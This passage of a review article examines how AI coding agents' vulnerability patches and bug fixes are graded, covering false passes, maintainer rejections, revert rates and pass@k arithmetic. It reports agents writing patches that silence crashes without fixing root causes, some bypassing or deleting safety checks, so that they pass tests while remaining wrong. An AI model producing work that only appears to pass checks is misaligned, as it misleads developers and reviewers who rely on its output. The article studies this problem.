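| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Rerunning the original crash input is a poor way to choose between agents. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score by only 2.3 points.

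Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed later validation. In 41 of them, it added a local check that other crash inputs could bypass. Other agents' patches stopped the crash by changing what the program does. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for 3D models, and the library then returned the wrong number of faces. Buttercup, an agent built for a security competition, prevented an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

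Requiring a patch to produce the same output as the reference could reject valid alternatives, as with the differential tests used on SWE-bench patches. Shen and colleagues therefore read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place.

PatchBench excludes bugs that an agent can fix in a function on the crash stack, so these failure rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities.

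### The developers' own tests

The study by Le and colleagues uses a more ordinary mix. It received wider attention through Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, an article for the news site Help Net Security. The dataset has 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, Le and colleagues extracted the tests that the developers had added along with their fix. They graded patches in four steps:

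1. Build the program with the patch.
2. Run each crash input ten times, in case the crash happens only sometimes.
3. Run the project's existing tests.
4. Add the developers' new tests and run the tests again.

The table compares three Claude models in the OpenCode agent. The last column is the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' new tests.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes new tests | Crash stopped, new tests failed |
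|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% (38 of 87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% (41 of 95) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% (33 of 101) |

Existing tests do little to identify bad patches here because nearly every patch passes them, including many that don't stop the crash. The last column suggests that newer models write fewer superficial patches, but each model had only one run, so part of the improvement may be chance.

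Le and colleagues also tried showing Sonnet 4.0 the crash input for each of the 62 Go bugs, which was a short, readable program. The agent then stopped 59 crashes, up from 43, but only 30 of its patches passed the developers' tests, up from 26. The crash input was also the grading test, so seeing it mostly helped the agent pass that test. Kernel agents showed a similar pattern when they could run the program that triggered the crash.

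For the 25 C and C++ bugs, instructions for building and testing the project raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%. The difference is only five bugs, but it shows how the same model could score quite differently on two benchmarks if only one provided such instructions.

Le and colleagues call a patch that silences the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong, since blocking a known attack has some value while a developer works on the real fix, as long as the bug report stays open.

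Some patches that fail the developers' tests may be correct. In one separate run, on the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the root cause and extended an existing test. The developers' new test changed the same lines, so the grader could not add it and recorded a failure. The main experiments avoid this problem by restoring the test files first. Tests can also be too narrow. *cve bench* (2026), a small evaluation on 20 vulnerabilities, originally had five security tests that rejected valid fixes, and correcting them raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points.

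### Right function, wrong behaviour

Shi and Xing also worked on an earlier, larger study that sorts the bad patches by type of error. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, on 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. Each combination had five attempts at every bug. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

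The developers usually create such a test by adding the expected result to the crash input. The result can be the program's output, an intermediate return value, or a particular error. The test therefore checks what the program does with the input once it no longer crashes.

PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers or letters, had a bug in how it checked the types of its arguments. PHP represents each type by a number, and a string is 6. To detect a mixture of types, `range()` checked whether the two arguments' type numbers added up to less than 12, the total for two strings. But a decimal number (type 5) and an argument of type 7 also add up to 12, so the function treated both as strings and crashed.

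The developer replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument. The tool's patch raises an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call that should return a list counting down from 9.9 in steps of 1, and the developer's new test checks for that list. With the tool's patch, PHP reports an error instead. Both patches edit the same function, so the tool's patch would have perfect function-level precision and recall.

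Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' patches and sorted them into three types.

| Type of error | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a different function from the developer's patch | 515 | 41.2% |
| Edits the right function but violates the program's specification | 680 | 54.4% |
| Edits the right function but uses poor coding practice | 55 | 4.4% |

Of these false passes, 59% were in the right function. A function-level location score could have flagged the other 41%, many of which add a check near the crash. In one case, Python crashed after a user deleted a required attribute of a class. The tool added a missing-value check to a general-purpose function, but the developer made the code that creates the object require the attribute.

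The large counts make the percentages look more certain than they are, because up to 30 patches can come from one bug. About 28% of the bugs had only false passes, while 31% had only patches that passed the new tests. The models also date from 2025.

The three categories do not include correct patches that a new test wrongly rejects, although audits of SWE-bench found many such cases. One test for the XML library libxml2 requires an exact error message, so a patch that rejected the invalid file with a different message would fail. The new tests also missed some errors. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and found 172 that bypassed a safety check, for example by deleting it. If these were added to the 1,250, 48% of the patches accepted by the usual tests would count as wrong.

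### Expert review and help with localisation

Given 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities, Codex with GPT-5.2 produced 153 patches that passed unusually thorough automatic checks, including 12 hours of fuzzing for related crashes. Wang and colleagues had three reviewers with a background in security research examine each of these patches, and the majority judged that 34 (22%) fixed only the symptom.

They also tested Kumushi, their own agent, which uses the same model but first gives it a ranked list of 20 functions that may contain the cause. Only 23 of its 152 accepted patches (15%) were symptom fixes. On the 144 bugs where both agents had an accepted patch, the reviewers, who didn't know which agent had written which patch, preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39 (p = 0.0065).

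This suggests that help with localisation can improve the quality of a fix even when it doesn't increase the number of patches that pass. But Kumushi's instructions also contained advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't receive, and Kumushi cost nearly five times as much per bug ($4.02 against $0.86). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of functions.

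Wang and colleagues also examined 24 bugs that another agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten attempts each. For 9 bugs, it never found or examined the place that the developer had edited. For another 9, it looked at the right line but edited somewhere else. For the last 6, it stayed on the right line but couldn't write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Localisation therefore explains 9 of the 24 failures if it means only finding the right place, and 18 if it also means choosing to edit there.

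### The first wrong step

In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tried to identify where repairs go wrong in silent failures, which are patches that pass the available functional checks but leave or introduce a security flaw. The flaws are in Python code and don't necessarily cause a crash. Six agent frameworks with six models produced 3,684 usable runs. Automatic security checks flagged 331 patches, and a manual review confirmed 95 silent failures.

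For each one, the method works backwards from the known flaw:

1. Compare the original file with the version after each edit. This shows whether the agent introduced the flaw or left an existing one in place.
2. Give a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the run one turn at a time without showing it what comes later. The model scores whether the agent recognised the threat and proposed a defence, and must quote the run as evidence.
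3. Find the earliest turn at which the agent proposed a defence that proved inadequate, or had a chance to deal with the threat but mentioned neither the threat nor a defence.
4. If no turn fits either description, choose the edit that introduced the flaw.

In one example, an agent planned to encrypt data with AES in ECB mode, which is insecure because identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks. It wrote the code two turns later. Comparing file versions would trace the flaw to the later turn, but this method traces it to the plan.

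| First wrong step | Cases | Nearest stage of repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not address a security requirement | 51 | Diagnosis |
| The agent chose an inadequate defence | 37 | Planning the fix |
| The code change itself was defective | 5 | Patch writing |
| Undetermined | 2 | – |

The stages in the last column only roughly match Bai and colleagues' categories, which don't include localisation. Their tasks didn't test it much either, since in 87 of the 95 cases the agent was given the vulnerable file and the name of the vulnerability at the start. The agent could still have missed the right function within the file, which would probably count as an unaddressed requirement. In 73 cases, the flaw was already in the file and the agent left it there.

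The figure of 5 for patch writing is probably too low. Once an agent has proposed a relevant defence, the rule treats that defence as inadequate if the final patch still contains the flaw, so an agent that implemented a good plan badly would count as having chosen a bad defence. All five cases attributed to patch writing come from Aider, which wrote its reasoning and its patch in a single message, so the failure could not be attributed to an earlier turn.

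A second language model identified the same type of first wrong step in 46 of 50 cases and the same turn in 39. The method is therefore fairly consistent, but no person checked whether the chosen steps were right. The 95 cases also come from only 19 tasks, with 16 from a single task. The study is reasonable evidence that agents often overlook a security requirement before they write any code, but it can't establish how often they write a bad patch from a good diagnosis.

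### A security vendor's test

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes how the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities, including flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel. The vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information given to the models.

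In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), Mierczuk and colleagues found that only 26% of the LLMs' patches removed the vulnerability without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the root cause in place.

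The 26% is weak evidence about vulnerabilities in general. The researchers chose complex bugs whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths, and the thousands of patches covered only six bugs. The two models also graded the patches, including their own. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, says the paper itself admits that this grading missed most defects. If that is right, the true share of good patches could be lower than 26%.

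## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

Language models graded the patches in 1Password's test, whereas METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had people read agents' patches. In its larger study, the readers were maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project merges.

Maintainers may reject a patch for lacking tests or documentation, or for ignoring the project's style, even if it fixes the bug. So a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the patch is wrong.

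### Four passing patches that nobody could merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and 38% of its runs passed them.

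METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. Four of these patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The counts below are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
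| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems | 2 | 7 |

Only the first problem makes a patch incorrect, so three of the four passing patches were apparently correct but unfit to merge. The other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that these problems are largely unrelated to whether the code works.

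One task was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one. METR judged the agent's core code functionally identical to the developer's, but the agent had repeated some unnecessary checks, ignored an existing helper function, and written inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes. The average estimate for the four passing patches was 26 minutes.

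Another task shows that even core behaviour can be hard to judge. The agent wrote a function that calls another function on each element of an array. Its version skips any gaps in the array and returns the array afterwards, while the developer's does neither. The issue doesn't specify which is right, and the tests don't cover the difference.

Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers didn't run the projects.

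### The maintainers' study

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) deals with both problems. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be a separate sample of patches that failed.

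The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They couldn't run tests, so METR told them that the patches had passed some tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

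As a control, METR included 47 reference patches. The projects had merged all of these years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%.

The published averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing patches and refused about 60%. Dividing the acceptance rate by 68% gives an adjusted rate of about 58%, which leaves about 42% refused. METR describes this as roughly half in its headline. On the adjusted scale, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' verdicts than when based on tests.

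The adjustment is rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 54% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. But the gap between the agents' patches and the human ones is too large to be due to chance.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They rated 85% of the human patches, and a little under 60% of the agents' passing patches, as at least 80% of the way there. Many rejections were therefore requests for a small amount of further work.

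### How many refusals were about correctness?

METR's two studies use different categories. The table sorts their reasons by whether they make a patch incorrect.

| Reason for refusal | Incorrect? | 2025 study (4 passing patches) | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong core behaviour | Yes | 1 | A recorded reason |
| Breaks other code | Yes | No separate category | A recorded reason, rarely given |
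| Missing tests or documentation | No | 4 lacked tests, 3 documentation | Maintainers ignored missing tests |
| Style and other code quality | No | 3 had formatting errors, 2 other problems | A recorded reason, often given |

The 2026 study shows the breakdown of reasons for refusal only in a bar chart, without percentages. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR describes basic functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals. Commenting on the chart in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul points out that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code.

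Studies that wrote extra tests for SWE-bench suggest that 10–20% of passing patches are wrong. If the maintainers refused all of those, and about 60% of passing patches overall, incorrect behaviour would explain roughly a sixth to a third of the refusals. The real share could be higher, because a maintainer may know of requirements that appear in neither the tests nor the reference patch. It could also be lower, because someone reading a patch without running it will miss some errors, especially damage to other parts of the program.

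The control is also a reason not to treat a refusal as proof of an error. The maintainers refused 15 of the 47 human patches, all of which pass the benchmark's tests and had satisfied an earlier reviewer. A few of these may contain bugs, but changing standards and differences of taste are more likely explanations for most of the refusals.

The distinction matters for METR's estimates of "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' verdicts. Maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code, so the gap overstates how often the model fails to fix the bug.

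The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more core errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed, and the maintainers complained only about their quality. GPT-5's code quality was notably worse than the Claude models'.

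The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers accepted a failed patch on only one of them. METR treats this as evidence that the tests rarely reject good work. But the maintainers also rejected most of the patches that passed, so they probably would have rejected many correct patches among those that failed. The true share of false rejections by the tests could easily be two or three times as high as 1 in 27, and METR didn't choose the sample at random.

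### Reviewers, revisions and newer models

The two scikit-learn maintainers split the patches between them, and the other projects had one reviewer each, so METR can't say how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest maintainer may be unusually strict, or agents may write worse patches for pytest, but METR can't tell which with only one reviewer.

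The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable patches, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. This seems right for formatting and documentation but is less clear for core errors, since an agent that has misunderstood the bug needs a reviewer to notice the mistake.

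All five models date from 2024 or 2025. METR found weak evidence that scores were rising more slowly when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, but it falls to 4.1, and could easily be due to chance, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release. We therefore can't use the trend to infer what has happened since.

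*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on later models. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks and grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that fails one. Such a patch scores zero, and the others are scored on quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

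These scores are not comparable with METR's, because Cognition wanted hard tasks and the scores combine mergeability with finer points of quality. But the agents received each project's guidelines on testing and style, so a lack of instructions can't fully explain the refusals.

One FrontierCode task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning that a C++ program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The code behaves correctly, since users see the same text either way. The maintainer still has a good reason to refuse the patch, which fails a blocker because the lines of a warning could end up in different places if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output.

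FrontierCode also uses location in its grading, through "scope" criteria rather than recall and precision. These criteria limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change, so a working patch can fail because it also edits unrelated code.

### Refusals and merges in real projects

Outside a study, a maintainer's refusal to merge a patch is even weaker evidence about its correctness. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% of respondents said they put off reviewing AI-written pull requests with vague descriptions, and 51% said the same of those with very large changes or missing tests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists "incorrect fix" as one of many reasons for closing such requests. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests in that study without comment, and some refuse to review AI-written code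 at all.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes for slow code and finds that projects merged 41% of those by agents and 80% of those by people. For most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also pass on the original, slow code. Making code faster shouldn't change its output, so this is expected, but it means the tests can't show whether the fix worked. Checking that would require timing the program before and after the fix.

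### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI had written about 90% of them by the company's own labels. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If most passing patches were seriously wrong, the company might have expected to undo much of its AI-written code.

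This figure doesn't show which individual changes developers later undid. That hardly matters across the whole company, since a revert usually undoes one pull request, but it means we can't compare how often AI-written and human-written changes were undone. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this shows only that developers seldom used AI to undo changes.

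A wrong change leads to a revert only if someone notices the error and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Roughly,

revert rate = w × n × u + c

where w is the share of merged changes that are wrong, n the share of those that developers notice, u the share of noticed errors that they undo, and c the rate of reverts for other reasons, such as a postponed feature. Suppose w is 10%, n is 40% and u is 25%. Errors then cause reverts of 1% of all changes. If w doubles to 20% while n halves to 20%, the rate is still 1%.

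Something like this could have happened at the company, where each developer had to keep track of twice as many changes. The share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and may have caught some of the errors that people no longer looked for.

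Developers may also repair an error instead of undoing the change. He and colleagues checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of their AI-written changes. Developers did so more often than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by a negligible 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78). The check doesn't show whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and it misses repairs by other developers. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

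The stable revert rate is decent evidence against a large number of changes that visibly broke the product, and He and colleagues claim little more than that. It can easily miss errors that appear only on unusual inputs. For example, the SymPy patch that accepts imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off could stay in a project for years before anyone tried that combination.

The results don't contradict METR's, because METR's maintainers judged an agent's first and only attempt, while the company's developers could correct the agent's work before and during review. The company was still merging about 85% of pull requests at the end of the study, though by then most had no written comment from a human reviewer.

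## Repeated attempts and what pass@k counts

The agents in METR's study had one attempt at each task. A single failure can't show whether a model is unable to write a fix or just doesn't write one every time. Running the agent repeatedly on the same task can help distinguish the two, especially if researchers also record where the agent made its edits in each attempt.

Suppose an agent edits the right function in all ten of its attempts at a task, so its localisation score is the same each time. If three attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@10 is 100%, which suggests that the model can write the fix but does so unreliably. If none pass, the model may lack some ability the fix requires, or the tests may reject correct patches. Ten failures could also be bad luck, because an agent with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt will fail all ten about 35% of the time.

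In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The model resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, but at least one of the 250 attempts passed on 56%. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. A later analysis of the same runs, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), found that the share of unsolved issues shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−0.12, where k is the number of attempts. Doubling the number of attempts therefore solves about 8% of the remaining issues.

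Some of the passes in these runs depended on unstable tests. On 34 of the 300 issues, the tests could give different results for the same patch. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sort the items, but some of the model's patches don't, and those patches pass only when the items happen to come out in the right order. Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the unstable issues.

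Newer models often fail the same task every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On most tasks, a model's five attempts either all passed or all failed. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run but failed all five attempts on 19 tasks, which account for 68% of its failed runs.

Mehta concludes that the agent repeats the same misreading of the issue, based on the finding that GPT-5's failed patches for a given task overlapped by 27% on average, compared with 1% for patches from different tasks. But patches for the same task usually edit the same files, so they would overlap more even if their errors were unrelated. Broken tests could also explain some of the repeated failures. At the rate Aggarwal and Hu found, a typical sample of 50 tasks would include 11 or 12 with suspect tests.

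In some evaluations, many tasks pass on some attempts and fail on others. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 1,087 tasks, of which the model always solved 379, sometimes solved 570 and never solved 138.

### How false passes inflate pass@k

For one task, let p be the chance that an attempt produces a correct patch that passes, and q the chance that it produces a wrong patch that passes. An attempt fails the tests with probability 1 − p − q, so

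measured pass@k = 1 − (1 − p − q)^k

true pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares the two for three imaginary tasks.

| p | q | Measured pass@10 | True pass@10 | Measured pass@20 | True pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 65% | 40% | 88% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The agent can't solve the first task, yet the benchmark reports a pass@20 of 64%. On the third task, the measured and true pass@10 are nearly equal.

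A false pass changes the result only if none of the k attempts is correct, so the error can't exceed (1 − p)^k, the probability that every attempt lacks a correct passing patch. With p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is less than 3%, however large q is. With p = 0, the error can reach 100%, and each extra attempt is another chance of a false pass. The error is therefore concentrated on the hardest tasks, where a high pass@k would otherwise be most impressive.

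*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that grade AI-generated images. It proposes a stricter measure that requires at least two of the k attempts to pass. For the impossible task in the table, this lowers the reported pass@20 from 64% to 26%, but it also excludes real successes that occur only once.

More attempts make it more likely that at least one patch passes, but they don't make a passing patch more likely to be correct. If a user picks one of the passing patches for a task at random, it is correct with probability p/(p + q), whatever the value of k. This is 0% for the first task in the table, 50% for the second and 91% for the third.

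With pass^k, the error is largest on easy tasks, because the measured value is (p + q)^k and the true value is p^k. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, every attempt passes the tests and the measured pass^5 is 100%, but the chance that all five patches are correct is 59%.

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p and q stay constant across attempts. Separate runs from a fresh copy of the repository come close to meeting these assumptions, but retries that build on an earlier attempt don't.

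Like pass rates, p and q have to be estimated separately for each task. Suppose an agent can't solve any task, and 5% of its attempts are false passes. If these are spread evenly across tasks, pass@20 is 64%. If they all come from 5% of tasks, where the agent makes the same undetected mistake every time, pass@20 is 5%. We know the average rate of false passes better than how it varies between tasks. Between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are probably wrong, and *SWE-Proof* (2026), which adds formal proofs to the benchmark, puts the share at about a quarter.

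### Sampling until a patch passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a developer keeps generating programs until one passes. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger sets of tests to check which of those programs were correct.

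Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. With unlimited attempts, a model passes every task it has any chance of passing, and its accuracy on those tasks approaches the average of p/(p + q), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and q is the chance that it passes but is wrong. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up.

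Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of accepted programs were wrong when more attempts were allowed. This share can rise even if p/(p + q) is constant for each task, because an agent usually passes the easy tasks within a few attempts. Later passes come mostly from harder tasks, where p is smaller. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows the same effect in mathematical reasoning, with a proof and with answers that experts checked. For example, if 2% of wrong answers pass, about 2% of the passing answers are wrong on a task where half of all answers pass. The share of passing answers that are wrong rises to 18% if one in ten answers passes, and to 100% if only one in fifty does.

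The harm from wrong code can outweigh the benefit of correct code. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and −4 to a wrong one, and ignored computing costs. With these values, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. On a single task, accepting a passing program is then worthwhile only if p is more than four times q, meaning that more than 80% of passing programs are correct.

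The exact limits probably don't carry over to coding agents, because the exercises were short and the models are now old. Even among those models, the share of wrong programs rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for Code Llama. The argument still applies to any agent whose tests can accept a wrong patch.

### Choosing one patch without the hidden tests

Someone fixing a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so they need another way to choose among the attempts. Brown and colleagues call the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt "coverage", and the ability to identify a successful attempt "precision". On SWE-bench, pass@k measures coverage, so *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats it as "not a deployable selection rule".

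An agent's pass@k can be much higher than its average success rate. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) tested an agent five times on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro. The agent resolved an average of 27 issues (54%) per run, and 35 in at least one of the five runs. To get all 35, a user would have to pick a passing patch for each of them.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. One method runs each patch against tests written by an agent. In another, an agent studies the repository and writes a checklist, called a rubric, which a model uses to score each patch.

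| Model that wrote the patches | Random choice | Agent-written tests | Rubric | Perfect choice (pass@16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed 56–63% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, and the agent-written tests closed 36–38%. This is a useful improvement, but both models still fell about 11 points short of pass@16.

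Selection seems to gain less when the patches come from stronger models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen patches resolved 78.2% of the 500 tasks, only seven tasks more than Claude alone (76.8%). Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have resolved 84.4%. The selector also had only three patches to choose from, rather than 16, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

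### Passing on every attempt

A user who plans to accept an agent's first patch cares more about pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% on SWE-bench Verified. In a group of five attempts at a task, all five therefore pass 49% of the time, all five fail 24% of the time, and the results are mixed 27% of the time. For the weaker DeepSWE-preview, the results are mixed 37% of the time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on other kinds of work, pass^3 scores were two to three times lower than pass@3 scores.

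Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word. DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 in one scaffold also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

An agent's tools can affect how often it repeats a success. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six sets of tools that offered similar capabilities in different forms. Three models attempted 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live ten times with each set. The table compares a plain command line with one that adds simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

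| Model | Command line: pass^5 | Command line: pass^9 | Simple tools added: pass^5 | Simple tools added: pass^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.6% | 2.0% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 26.6% | 30.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 28.3% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the simple tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which were most common with Qwen. Qwen's pass^9 rose 4.7-fold, but only tasks with nine or ten successes count towards this score, so the whole increase comes from about five tasks. The gain persisted when the researchers ran three times as many attempts.

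Average resolve rates were similar with all six sets of tools. If the average stays the same, a higher pass^k means successes are concentrated on fewer tasks. That is good for someone who accepts the first patch, but could be worse for someone who can retry and recognise a good one.

Another set of tools let the agents search the repository in ordinary language. With these tools, all three models read a wider range of files over their ten attempts and reached more of the relevant ones. But their final patches were hardly more varied, and the models didn't resolve many more tasks. This is further evidence that better search doesn't necessarily lead to a better fix.

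*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails on a task. GPT-5 would therefore count as perfectly consistent on the 19 tasks it failed five times each.

### Agents as judges of their own patches

Repeated attempts would be much more useful if agents could tell which of their patches were correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests whether they can, using BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results.

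The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Much of this drop comes from compounding, since an agent with a 95% success rate would complete 20 independent requests in a row only 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of the chains without failing at any step, and the 51% also includes chains where they failed at a step but fixed the failure by the end.

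Results for individual requests are better evidence that undetected mistakes cause further failures. Agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points more often when working on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' code.

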